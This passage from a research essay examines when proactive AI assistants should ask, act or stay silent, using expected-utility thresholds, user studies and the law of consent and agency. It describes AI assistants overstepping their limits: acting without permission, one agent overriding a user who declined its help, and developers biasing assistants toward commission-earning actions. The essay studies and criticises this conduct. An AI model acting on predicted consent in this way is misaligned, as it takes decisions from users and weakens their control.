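Asking can also be useful when the agent is nearly certain what the user wants, because the answer may give it permission it lacks. At a *p* of 0.99, the assistant learns almost nothing about Ines's wishes by asking. But if it has no authority to write to Tom, her yes lets it send the reply.

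### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

A single confidence cutoff can be too low for one action and too high for another. If the assistant acted whenever it was at least 90% sure and asked otherwise, then at a *p* of 0.95 it would cancel the dental appointment, with an expected value of −0.5, although asking is worth 6.55. At 0.6, it would ask about the calendar entry, which is worth 3.4, although adding the entry without asking is worth 4.4.

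Tang and colleagues give a general formula. If an option's value is *u*ᵢ + *pd*ᵢ, where *u*ᵢ is its value when there is no need and *d*ᵢ is how fast its value rises with the probability of need, options *i* and *j* are equally good at

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / (*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ)

For asking and sending in Ines's case, this is (−2 + 20) / (30 − 9), or 0.86 again. A poorly worded reply would have lower values and a different crossing point, even if the probability that she needs help stayed the same. In general, a fixed cutoff on that probability is sure to be right only if the advantage of intervening rises with the probability and everything else about the action stays the same.

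The cutoffs also move when the agent has another option. Suppose it can leave a draft in Ines's folder, worth +6 if she wants the reply and −0.5 if she doesn't. Leaving a draft is then the best choice when the probability that she wants the reply is between 0.08 and 0.60, and asking is best only from 0.60 to 0.86. The agent therefore needs less confidence to leave a draft than to ask, even though asking may seem more cautious. Tang and colleagues warn against treating ask, assist and act as a simple scale of increasing autonomy.

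This assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If the assistant puts the chance that Ines wants the reply at 0.9, but she wants it in only seven of every ten such cases, sending it is worth 1 on average, not the 7 the assistant expects. Asking would have been worth 4.3.

### What earlier research found about interruptions

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of when always-on assistants should intervene, Tao An finds two groups of researchers who have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group modeled the burden of interruptions in detail, but the systems they studied could do little after interrupting someone. Since 2024, the other group has built capable agents but has considered that burden only piecemeal, for example as a penalty for false alarms or as mental effort.

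Much of the older work dealt with messages and phone calls. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) weighed the cost of interrupting someone with an email alert against the cost of delivering it late. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, describes a later system by Horvitz and colleagues that estimated the cost of letting a phone call through by predicting how interruptible the person was and whether they would attend the meetings in their calendar. The survey also reports work by Rosenthal and colleagues, who asked phone users about interruptions in different situations. Some people didn't mind interruptions at work while others found them very disruptive, so assuming the same cost of interruption for everyone would suit many people badly.

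In a group, an interruption takes up several people's attention. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) keeps the AI's contribution to a group chat fixed and tests only its timing, against the participants' own judgments. Many other tests allow only one correct moment per conversation, and often use artificial conversations.

An agent can make a question less intrusive by first signaling that it has something to contribute. In *Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent joined group discussions of research papers. In the first part it spoke as soon as it decided to, and in the second it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. Average agreement that it was "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 to 4.70, while ratings of its timing stayed about the same. Because the hand-raising always came second, part of the improvement may be due to people getting used to the agent.

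### Studies with programmers

Programming is convenient for measuring the benefits of unrequested help, because researchers can log every edit and test whether the code works. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 university students each work for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. All the assistants used GPT-4o. The standard proactive version made suggestions after the student had been idle for five seconds, at intervals of at least 20 seconds, and immediately after code failed to run. A second version could also preview a suggestion as changes to the student's own code. A third, more persistent version cut the minimum interval to five seconds, offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, and left out some of the instructions guiding their content.

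| Proactive version | Increase in share of tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version helped students pass almost as many additional tests as the one with previews, but far fewer wanted it. Many called it distracting or annoying. Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the standard version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1). These differences in use weren't statistically significant, but the difference in preference was. Looking only at the students' code would have missed most of the downsides of the extra interruptions.

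Proactivity accounts for only part of the gains. The proactive versions could also see the students' code, which the ordinary assistant couldn't, and some students said they preferred the proactive assistant because it had more context. A fairer comparison would have included an assistant that could read the code but waited for a question. The tasks were also short and chosen by the researchers, and all the participants were students. They couldn't turn the suggestions off, although several said they would have liked to.

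*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the disruption. Its 18 participants each completed three coding tasks, one with an assistant that responded only to prompts and written code comments, one with a proactive agent, and one with a proactive agent that also showed a cursor where it was working and kept separate conversations beside the relevant code. They took an average of 34.5 seconds to understand and use each response from the prompt-based assistant, compared with 19.8 and 18.7 seconds for the two proactive agents. But task times, which averaged just under 17 minutes, didn't differ significantly between the versions.

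On a seven-point scale, participants rated disruption at 1.56 for the prompt-based assistant, 4.61 for the plain proactive agent and 3.78 for the proactive agent with a cursor showing where it was working. Participants said the cursor helped, and it may have, but the difference between the two proactive agents' ratings wasn't statistically significant.

The two proactive agents intervened 398 times. Participants used 53% of the interventions, ignored or failed to notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive, meaning they stopped to deal with the agent and then dismissed or reversed what it had done. They engaged with about two-thirds of the interventions that came after they ran the program, but ignored about half of those that came after they finished a block of code, many of which only acknowledged the work and offered further help. Disruptions were most common while participants were writing code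 (18 cases, compared with four during debugging).

Pu and colleagues also programmed the agents to intervene when someone was inactive, on the theory that an idle person has attention to spare. Participants said they were often thinking hard at those moments and would rather ask for help if they got stuck. Chen and colleagues had more success using inactivity as a signal, but their standard assistant showed brief summaries that students could open or ignore.

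A participant in Pu and colleagues' study described an agent that asked which of them should write a line of code. The participant said, "No, I'll write it," but the agent replied that it would write the line, and then did. The question interrupted the participant without any benefit, because the answer didn't change what the agent did.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a field study in which developers used a proactive assistant in their own coding software for five days. They engaged with 52% of its interventions after a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes, but with 31% of those that followed an AI edit they had just declined. They took 45.4 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101.4 seconds for answers they had requested. Engagement rates remained stable through the week, but the number of active users dropped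 from 18 to eight. People who disliked the interruptions may have stopped using the assistant, in which case the stable rates describe those who liked it.

### Sixteen writers at work

A writing assistant has fewer clear signs of when to help. For *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, a 2026 study by Google DeepMind and Cornell University, Zhang, Davis and colleagues had 16 employees of a large software company use a proactive writing assistant for a week. All already used AI for writing at least weekly. They chose what to write and completed 66 sessions, averaging about 17 minutes each.

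The participants designed their own "partners," such as one that suggested evidence or one that challenged an argument. For each partner, they chose events, such as a pause, the end of a sentence or a selection of text, that prompted the system to check whether to offer help. They also described in words when the partner should step in, for example when a claim lacked evidence. If the conditions were met, a small tag with the partner's name appeared beside the text. The writer could click it to read the suggestion, then ask the partner to write or revise text, and finally accept or reverse the change. If the writer didn't click the tag, it faded after 15 seconds.

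The writers ignored 58% of the 1,100 tags that appeared, including 64% of those that followed a pause, 56% of those at the end of a sentence and 35% of those that followed a selection. As in Pu and colleagues' study, a pause could mean that someone was stuck or concentrating. Selecting text was a better sign that the writer wanted help with it. After a selection, writers asked the partner to change the document 54% of the time, compared with 12% after a pause.

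The writers ignored most of the tags but still rated the support, on average, 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness and 7.9 for timeliness. Several said the tags were easy to ignore because they were small, stayed out of the main text and disappeared by themselves. Under the expected-utility rule, a low success rate was acceptable because an unwanted suggestion did so little harm. Silence could also be a mistake, and one participant recalled a moment when a partner should have appeared but didn't.

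The study had no comparison group, and Zhang and colleagues present it as an exploration of the design. Writers who choose their own partners may also be more forgiving than people who receive suggestions from an assistant that someone else configured.

### Help that makes people feel less competent

Unrequested help can burden people in ways besides interrupting them. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether it also makes people feel less capable. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Each read that help came either at their request or unprompted, from either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence."

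The average threat score for ChatGPT was 2.37 when participants had asked for help and 2.70 when they hadn't. For Taylor, a person, it rose from 1.83 to 2.83. Unrequested help was therefore about equally threatening from either source, and Taylor was less threatening than ChatGPT only when participants had asked for help. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the technology again.

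The second experiment, with 571 participants, compared three versions of an AI add-on for PowerPoint: one that waited for a request (threat score 2.47), one that offered help and asked whether to proceed (2.93), and one that had already produced a draft presentation (2.84). It found no evidence that asking first was less threatening than going ahead.

This doesn't mean an agent might as well skip the question. Even in the last version, the AI only produced a draft that the participant could throw away, and the experiment didn't include an agent that sent the presentation to the client. If the help being unrequested lowers the utility of asking and acting equally, the expected-utility rule favors silence more often. Subtracting 1 from both options in Ines's example raises the threshold for asking from 0.22 to 0.33 and leaves the threshold for acting at 0.86.

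The task also seems to matter. In an experiment with 135 participants, *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that unrequested help was more threatening when the task was important to a person's sense of identity. Ines might welcome an unrequested fix to her calendar and resent one to her drawings, even if both were correct. These experiments used imagined situations, so they measure how people expect to feel and what they say they would do. The threat could fade with use, or grow as the agent takes over more of the work.

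### Who chooses the values

The studies provide some of the quantities needed to apply the rule, such as the seconds it takes to read a suggestion, but they don't show how to weigh these against each other. For example, suppose that in the writing study every tag a writer opened did some good and every ignored one did some harm. The tags were then beneficial overall only if an ignored tag did less than about 72% as much harm as an opened one did good, and nobody knows whether that was true.

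Agents with wider powers have more to weigh. Tang and colleagues' formula values a step by adding its immediate benefit to the task and a weighted long-term benefit that the user endorses, then subtracting weighted penalties for interruption, questions, mistakes and loss of privacy. Someone has to set those weights, for example by deciding how many minutes saved would justify searching Ines's private messages. An contrasts this with mobile health, where researchers can randomly vary whether an app sends a prompt and then measure an agreed short-term outcome. General-purpose assistants have no such outcome, so developers lack a shared, validated measure for training them.

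The person who picks the values may also have an interest in the result. Suppose a developer earns something each time an assistant acts, and so adds 5 to the value of acting. In Ines's example, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.86 to 0.62. At a *p* of 0.7 the assistant now acts, although asking would be worth 3.3 more to her. Its estimate of what she wants hasn't changed, so a test of how well it infers intent wouldn't reveal the problem.

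Even without measurements, an agent can't avoid these judgments. Horvitz points out that choosing a threshold directly already implies a set of utilities. A developer whose system acts when it is at least 90% confident and otherwise stays silent treats a wrong action as nine times as bad as a right one is good. Writing the utilities down at least lets other people see them and object.

Rough values are often good enough, particularly for serious actions. If the loss from wrongly canceling the dental appointment is 100 instead of 200, the threshold for acting falls only from 0.985 to 0.97, and if the loss is 400, it rises to 0.993. In each case the assistant should almost always ask. The threshold for the calendar entry is more sensitive, rising from 0.40 to 0.67 when the loss doubles from 4 to 8, but a wrong guess there does little harm.

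Users can also set the values themselves. LookOut came with defaults, but people could enter their own utilities or choose the two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Few people would know whether they wanted a threshold of 0.86 or 0.9, but they could probably say how many needless questions they would accept to prevent one wrong email to a client. Tang and colleagues also allow for a fixed budget of interruptions or questions, which limits the total burden without requiring a value for each one. They warn against maximizing acceptance, trust or engagement by default, since an agent could raise its acceptance rate by choosing moments when people are likely to say yes.

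These replies address the missing measurements better than they address the developer's incentives. A company that profits from interventions can still choose defaults that favor intervening, and most users won't know what a neutral setting would be. Outside testers could give an assistant pairs of cases that differ only in whether the developer earns a commission, and check whether its probability threshold for acting is lower when the developer does.

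## What counts as consent to an action nobody requested

An assistant can have accurate probabilities and fair values and still lack permission. Even if it is 99% sure that Ines would like it to offer Tom Friday at three, she hasn't necessarily agreed to that. Whether she has depends on what consent is, which philosophers and lawyers have debated mostly in connection with medicine, sex and contracts.

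### What consent does and requires

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong someone. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) describes it as a way of giving permission or waiving a right. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares the effect to magic, because a person can create rights for others merely by deciding to. Software that searches Ines's mailbox for Tom's earlier messages is doing her a service if she has agreed to the search, and snooping if she hasn't.

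Consent usually has to meet four conditions. Ines must be informed. If she accepted "calendar help" without learning that it included canceling appointments on other people's websites, she hasn't agreed to cancellations. Her agreement must be voluntary, which it wouldn't be if a client refused to pay her until she switched the assistant on. It must be specific enough to show which acts it covers. And she must be able to revoke it, at least for anything the assistant hasn't done yet. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, also requires the person to be competent to decide, which matters if a family installs an assistant for a relative with dementia.

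### Six kinds of consent and one meeting

If the assistant asks, "Shall I tell Tom you can do Friday at three?" and Ines taps yes, she gives express consent, meaning consent in words or an equivalent sign. Her consent covers that reply but not any change to her dental appointment.

She could also have consented in January by telling the assistant, "You can offer clients any free weekday afternoon." This is standing permission, or consent in advance to a class of future actions. The assistant could then write to Tom while she is on the building site, and she would have consented to the message without seeing it.

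Implied consent is consent that a person gives by conduct. If Ines forwards Tom's email to the assistant without comment, she is handing it over, much as a patient who holds out an arm to a nurse with a syringe is agreeing to the injection. Her habit of answering clients the same day is good evidence that she wants Tom to get a quick answer, but it isn't implied consent, because it isn't directed at the assistant and she would do the same without one.

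Presuming consent means treating a person as having agreed because people in that position usually would. Perhaps 95 of every 100 architects would be glad to have the reply sent, but Ines may be one of the other five, and the estimate uses no information specific to her. Presumed consent is close to what Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, calls imputed consent, a legal fiction that treats someone as having made a choice she never made. One of his examples is the rule that by marrying, a woman consents to sex with her husband from then on.

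Hypothetical consent is the claim that a particular person would have agreed if asked. An assistant with five years of Ines's messages could have much better grounds for this claim than for a presumption about architects in general, but Ines still hasn't done anything to give consent.

Ratification is approval after the action. Ines finds the Friday message in her sent mail and tells the assistant, "Good, thanks." She has ratified the message, but the assistant sent it without permission, and she could just as easily have been angry.

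Express consent, standing permission and implied consent all depend on something Ines did before the assistant acted. Presumed and hypothetical consent require nothing from her, so a system that infers intent can generate them for almost any action.

### Why a prediction is not consent

The central argument is short:

1. Consent is something a person does.
2. A prediction that a person would agree is not something that person does.
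3. So a prediction that a person would agree, even an accurate one, is not consent.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, uses a comparison to explain why one might think hypothetical consent lacks the force of actual consent. Water that would have been available under other circumstances does not relieve a person's thirst. Similarly, on this view, the power to give permission has its usual effect only when the person who holds it uses it.

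Even if an agent correctly predicts that someone would agree to an action, that person can still have a complaint about not being asked. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, people in Oh and colleagues' study trusted an agent less when it did the right thing at a depth they hadn't wanted.

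Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think consent is a state of mind. Hurd argues that a mental state without any observable conduct is enough for what she calls prima facie consent, although factors such as youth or duress can still deprive it of force. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) accept that a promise doesn't exist until someone communicates it, but deny that this is true of consent. In one of their cases, Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. If consent is a state of mind, Jim had Jane's consent without knowing it.

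Dougherty, by contrast, holds that consent always requires public behavior, and that when the stakes are high the behavior must be communication. He replies that Jane meets the first requirement because she told Ken to invite Jim. In *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, Smith (2024) explains why he thinks behavior matters. Two people must be able to hold each other to account for ignoring consent, so they must share a belief about whether one of them consented, and each must believe that the other holds it. A private thought can't normally produce that shared belief.

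Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out that "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone" sounds odd, which supports Dougherty's view. It adds, however, that most jurisdictions define legal consent as a mental state.

The argument about prediction holds whether or not consent is a mental state. If it is, the first premise becomes "Consent is a decision or attitude that a person actually has." Ines hasn't read Tom's email, so she has no attitude toward Friday at three, and a forecast of the attitude she would form doesn't count as one she actually has.

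The two views do differ if Ines reads the email at lunch, thinks "the assistant can deal with that," and puts her phone away. An assistant that then writes to Tom has her consent on Hurd's view but not on Dougherty's. But the assistant can't tell whether she thought that or "I'll call Tom tonight." In the debate about sexual consent, where most of these arguments arose, Alexander and his co-authors accept that a person is culpable for going ahead despite a significant risk that the other isn't consenting. So on either view, a developer would have good reason to design the assistant to wait for some outward sign of consent.

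Accurate prediction still has some moral value. Dougherty separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is, since stealing a pear and committing murder are both impermissible but not equally bad. He thinks a nonconsensual act is much worse when it is also against the person's will. So the assistant wrongs Ines less by sending a reply she would have wanted than by sending one she would have refused.

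### Objections from everyday practice

Suppose Ines has had a secretary, Marta, for ten years. Marta would see Tom's email, offer him Friday and mention it to Ines that evening, and Ines would be pleased. If Marta can do this because she knows Ines well, it may seem that software that knows Ines equally well can too.

Marta can rely on her role as well as her prediction, because Ines hired her as a secretary and secretaries arrange meetings. Max-EuP's *Authority of Agents* (2012), an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that a person can gain authority by implication when someone appoints them to a position that generally involves making transactions for others. American law also extends authority to whatever is necessary or incidental to the task. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, illustrates the limits with someone told to repair a car's brakes. That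 person hardly needs express permission to use a half-inch socket, but reading the instruction as authority to open a laboratory for new braking technology would be a stretch.

Marta's authority has also grown over time. DeMott's *Ratification* cites a rule that if a principal knew of similar past actions and acquiesced in them, this helps show that the agent reasonably understood what the principal wanted. An AI assistant could build up implied permission in the same way if Ines saw what it was doing. For now, though, the job title implies little, because people don't have as clear a shared idea of what a proactive agent does as they have of what a secretary does.

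Emergency medicine is a harder case for the argument. A doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion without her consent, and a common justification is that she would have agreed. If hypothetical consent can justify a transfusion, it should presumably also justify an AI agent sending an email unasked.

One reply is that hypothetical consent plays no part in justifying treatment, even in the hospital. Enoch sets out the argument this way. If the transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent, and she would consent because she wants to live, then it is permissible because she wants to live, and her hypothetical consent is irrelevant. He accepts that her wish to live explains why the transfusion is permissible, but denies that this makes her hypothetical consent irrelevant. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and different structures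 can make a substance soluble. A biologist can still explain an effect by saying that the substance dissolves, because it makes no difference which structure is responsible. Similarly, the doctor may need to know only that the patient would agree, and not whether she would do so from fear of death or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper.

Enoch's main evidence that hypothetical consent sometimes matters is a comparison between unconscious patients who would refuse treatment if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who, in Enoch's example, rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Another is a man who is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic. Her refusal expresses a commitment she identifies with, whereas he may wish he could get rid of his fear.

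Enoch uses such cases to distinguish two concerns that people group together as autonomy. Nonalienation is living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word. He illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. Her refusal threatens none of his deep commitments, but if he insists, he gets to decide how much salt to use. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not the one for sovereignty, because a decision someone would have made under other conditions can't replace the one that person is entitled to make.

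An unconscious patient can't decide for herself, so her doctor can only try to respect her commitments, but Ines can decide as soon as she looks at her phone. If the assistant writes to Tom without asking because it knows her well, it may act in keeping with her values, but it still takes a decision away from her. Predicting that she would refuse, however, can be a good reason not to act. If Ines keeps Saturdays free for religious reasons, the assistant shouldn't offer Tom a Saturday, even if she once carelessly told it to offer "any free slot."

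Small intrusions may be an exception. Enoch mentions Dougherty's suggestion that it is fine to gently touch a sleeping train passenger at the last stop, since the passenger would have agreed. Marking Friday at three as provisionally busy in Ines's calendar seems similar. The prediction that she would agree is evidence that she wouldn't mind, and if it is wrong, she has lost almost nothing. This reasoning doesn't extend to messages sent from her account.

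The third objection is that having to ask before every step may make an assistant more trouble than a paper diary. But one standing permission can replace hundreds of questions, and the law already allows such permissions to be broad. DeMott notes that a principal may consent to everything an agent does on her behalf without approving each deal. Consent must be more specific when the agent's own interests are involved, as when it sells something to its principal. Ines could therefore give her assistant wide freedom to arrange meetings but require separate approval for purchases that earn its developer a commission.

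A developer might try to avoid asking for consent each time by having a user agree once to "anything the assistant predicts you would approve." She has then done something to give consent, but she has little idea what she has agreed to, because that depends on a model she can't inspect and changes whenever the developer updates it. Her consent would be much more credible if she limited it, for example to rescheduling meetings with existing clients until the end of March, and never at the expense of a medical appointment.

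### Authority and ratification in American law

The law of agency deals with people who act for others. Under the American rules, summarized in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act that way, and the belief accords with what the principal has expressed to her in words or conduct. If Ines mutters to her partner that she wishes someone would move that dental appointment, an assistant listening through the kitchen speaker has learned what she wants, but she hasn't addressed the assistant.

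A prediction about what the principal wants can end an agent's authority more easily than it can create it. An agent loses actual authority when circumstances should lead her to conclude that the principal would no longer assent, even if the principal hasn't said so. Suppose Ines lets her assistant accept any meeting that Tom proposes, and Tom then sues her. The assistant should stop accepting his meetings without waiting for Ines to withdraw permission. Software could follow the same pattern by suspending a permission when it predicts the principal would refuse, while never treating a predicted yes as permission.

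The American Law Institute also defines valid consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, such as taking a payment from the other side. The agent must act in good faith and disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must concern a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. By this standard, a sentence about "partners" in the terms of service wouldn't entitle an assistant to steer Ines toward a clinic that pays its developer.

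The rules on ratification are strict. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition, under which a person ratifies an act by affirming it after someone else has done it, and the act then takes effect as if that other person had had actual authority. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, adds that the principal must know all the material facts and that the approval must identify the act, so an open-ended approval doesn't count.

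She illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 case from Colorado. A lawyer settled his client's car accident claim without permission, cashed the $25,000 check and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money, the client had ratified the settlement. The court found that he hadn't clearly done so, because nothing he signed indicated that accepting the payment would have that effect.

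Silence usually isn't ratification, but it can be if earlier dealings have taught the other side to read it as agreement, or if the principal knowingly keeps the benefit of the act. South African courts are especially cautious and find ratification only if the principal's conduct has no other reasonable interpretation.

Suppose an AI assistant accepts Tom's Thursday slot for a meeting with Ines and cancels her dentist appointment. Ines finds out on Wednesday evening, but goes to the meeting because Tom has rearranged his day. DeMott observes that principals sometimes ratify an act only to avoid a greater loss, and that the law therefore tends to limit how far ratification excuses the agent. The same caution would suit AI assistants, because an assistant that recorded Ines's attendance as approval would treat it as permission to cancel her medical appointments in future.

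The analogy with agency law is weakest on the agent's side. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even if it serves as an intermediary. An agent agrees to act for the principal, owes them loyalty and may have to compensate them, and software can do none of these things in the legal sense. The company that runs the assistant can, but it also has its own revenue to consider and may never have agreed to be Ines's agent. Her "Good, thanks" also may not be ratification in the strict sense. In the case the American Law Institute describes, the court held that companies couldn't ratify an advertising text message sent by a firm that wasn't their agent. The rules are more useful as a model for designing permissions than as a way for Ines to recover her losses.

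### Unasked help in civil law

Legal systems that descend from Roman law have rules for people who look after someone else's affairs without being asked. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces these rules to duties among friends and between patrons and clients in Rome. In a typical case, a neighbor repairs a dilapidated house while its owner is away. The neighbor has to take proper care, account for what he did and hand over anything he gained. He can claim his expenses if the intervention was justified. The owner's claims against him hold whether or not it was justified, since an owner needs more protection from a selfish intruder than from a well-meaning friend.

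Jansen points out that theories basing these rules on predicted consent have always limited them to preventing harm, because nobody has to tolerate interference that is merely useful. From the 18th century, some writers explained the rules as a fictitious contract based on the owner's presumed consent. Economists have since described a hypothetical contract, one that the parties would have made if negotiating had been practical. Under either theory, the rules would cover shutting off the water because a pipe has burst in Ines's empty apartment, but not offering Tom a Friday slot, which is merely useful.

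The rules also place the risk of a wrong guess on the helper. Some scholars have proposed that a helper who carefully but wrongly judged what the owner needed should still recover his expenses, but Jansen reports that the law has never accepted this. If the same rule applied to assistants, a developer couldn't bill Ines for an unwanted purchase by showing that its model was well calibrated. French and German judges have also become less willing to award fees to professionals who help without being asked, after cases involving unwanted medical services and firms that search for heirs. Those firms found work that nobody had requested and then charged for it, which is uncomfortably close to how an assistant that earns commissions makes money.

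Under the German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*, someone who acts for another person without authorisation must notify that person as soon as practicable and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for their decision. A developer could adopt this rule almost unchanged for an AI agent.

Other features of these rules fit AI assistants poorly. The rules developed for strangers and neighbors who stepped in occasionally, when the owner was hard to reach, whereas Ines installed the assistant herself, it could intervene several times a day, and it can usually reach her within hours. The rules also mostly determine who pays afterward and give little guidance on whether the helper should have stepped in. Many countries don't have them. Jansen notes that the common law, which England and the United States share, has no such general institution and grants similar remedies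 only in very specific circumstances.

### Consent under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, regulates the use of personal data. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The explanatory text before the articles rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent. European data protection law therefore adopts the view that consent requires behavior, so an assistant can't obtain a user's consent under it by inferring that the user would have ticked the box.

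Article 7 also requires the company to be able to demonstrate that Ines consented. If she gives consent in a document that also covers other matters, the request must stand out from the rest and use plain language. She can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. A court judging whether she consented freely must give great weight to whether the company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. If Ines could have her calendar managed only by letting the developer study her emails for advertising, her consent to that use would be in doubt.

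The GDPR's duty to demonstrate consent carries over well to proactive agents, and is one reason to keep a record of permissions. But the GDPR covers the use of data, not everything a system does with the results. Ines may have validly consented to let an assistant read her calendar without agreeing to let it cancel anything. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company might instead argue that it has to read her email to provide the service she signed up for, in which case it wouldn't need her consent.

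The requirement that consent be specific is hard for a proactive agent to meet, because part of its job is finding uses for the data. A stated purpose such as "to help with your day" tells Ines little, and a list of every possible use would be too long to read. Withdrawing consent also affects only future actions, so Ines can stop the assistant from using her calendar tomorrow, but that doesn't restore the dental appointment.

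### Limit or cost

A developer who accepts that a prediction isn't permission still has to decide how an assistant should weigh the lack of it. One possibility is to treat it as a cost. The assistant then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) − *λN*(*a*)

where *U*(*a*) is the expected benefit, *N*(*a*) is 1 if the user hasn't permitted the action and 0 if she has, and *λ* is the penalty for acting without permission. However high the penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The alternative is to treat permission as a limit, so that the assistant considers only actions the user has permitted and chooses the best of those.

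Tang and colleagues propose a model in which permission must hold at every step, while burdens such as interruptions need to stay within a budget only on average over time. They want to distinguish burdensome actions from those the agent must not take without consent. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may still ask. Later approval changes the permission record only from then on, so unlike in agency law, ratification can't authorize an action retroactively.

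A limit has other advantages over a penalty. A developer that earns money from interventions has a reason to set *λ* low. Outsiders can check an action against a list of permissions more easily than they can check an estimate of its benefits. An assistant that considers many options will also tend to find the ones whose benefits it has overestimated. If it considers 1,000 unauthorized actions a day, and once in 10,000 cases overestimates the benefit by enough to outweigh the penalty, it will overstep about every ten days. Under a limit, these overestimates wouldn't lead it to overstep if the permission record was correct.

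For most everyday actions, the developer's choice of approach makes little difference. With the values used earlier for the reply to Tom, acting is better than asking by 21*p* − 18 before any penalty, where *p* is the probability that Ines wants the assistant to send it. This is at most 3, so any penalty *λ* above 3 makes asking better, even if the assistant is certain. Making the reply more valuable doesn't change this, because she gets the same benefit if the assistant asks first and she says yes. The exception is when she can't answer in time. If the assistant is certain what she wants and waiting for her answer would lose *D* units of value, acting without permission is better than asking by 2 + *D* − *λ*.

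Emergencies are the strongest case for treating lack of permission as a penalty to weigh against an action's benefits, rather than as a strict limit. Suppose a pipe bursts in Ines's kitchen while she is on a long flight. Her assistant can close the main valve, but she has never given it permission to control the plumbing. If six hours of flooding would lose 500 units of value and the penalty for acting without permission is 100, the assistant closes the valve. Under a strict limit, it sends her a question that she won't see until she lands. Nearly everyone, including Ines, would want the valve closed. Doctors and civil-law judges also accept necessary help without consent, and the GDPR lets companies use personal data without consent to protect someone's life. A strict limit also treats every lack of permission alike, whereas Dougherty's distinction suggests that some unauthorized acts are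 much worse than others.

Defenders of a limit can reply that Ines should grant permission for emergencies in advance. During setup, the assistant could ask whether it may shut off the water if it detects a leak. Tang and colleagues also don't count an alarm as a proactive intervention when the rules require the agent to raise it, because the agent has no real option to stay silent. Advance permission and required alarms would together cover most burst pipes and fires, but no list will include every emergency. Because a strict limit never lets an assistant make its own exceptions, some preventable harm will occur.

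A better compromise is to keep the limit but add a narrow exception. The assistant could act without permission only if serious harm were imminent, it had tried and failed to reach Ines, and the step were easy to reverse and the least intrusive one that would work. It would then have to tell her immediately. This differs from a high penalty for acting without permission, because a large enough expected gain could outweigh any penalty. If an apartment Ines had hoped to buy came up for sale at half its value while she was on a flight, an assistant restrained only by a penalty might pay the deposit. The exception wouldn't allow that, because missing a bargain isn't an emergency.

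The exception depends on how well the assistant recognizes emergencies. If a faulty sensor makes it close the valve, Ines can open it again when she gets home. If it mistakes a quiet weekend for a medical crisis and sends an ambulance crew to break down her door, the harm is much harder to undo. Acting on a suspected medical emergency should therefore require her permission in advance or much stronger evidence.

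## How permission is set, limited and withdrawn

An assistant that can't treat its predictions as consent needs another way to determine what it may do. Tang and colleagues propose a separate permission record, a checkable list of what the user has allowed. The record changes only through a verified grant, change or withdrawal of permission, or when an entry expires.

### A sample entry

Suppose that in January Ines gets tired of approving every reply about meeting times and creates this entry in the assistant's settings:

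| Field | Ines's entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | Ines, on January 12, after unlocking her phone with her fingerprint |
| Action | Send an email that offers a new time for a meeting |
| Recipients | Tom and four other clients, listed by email address |
| Data | The client's email and the free and busy times in her calendar |
| Purpose | Rescheduling a meeting that the client wants to move |
| Limits | Weekday afternoons only; one offer per meeting; no changes to other appointments |
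| Expires | March 31 |
| Notice | Tell Ines the same day |

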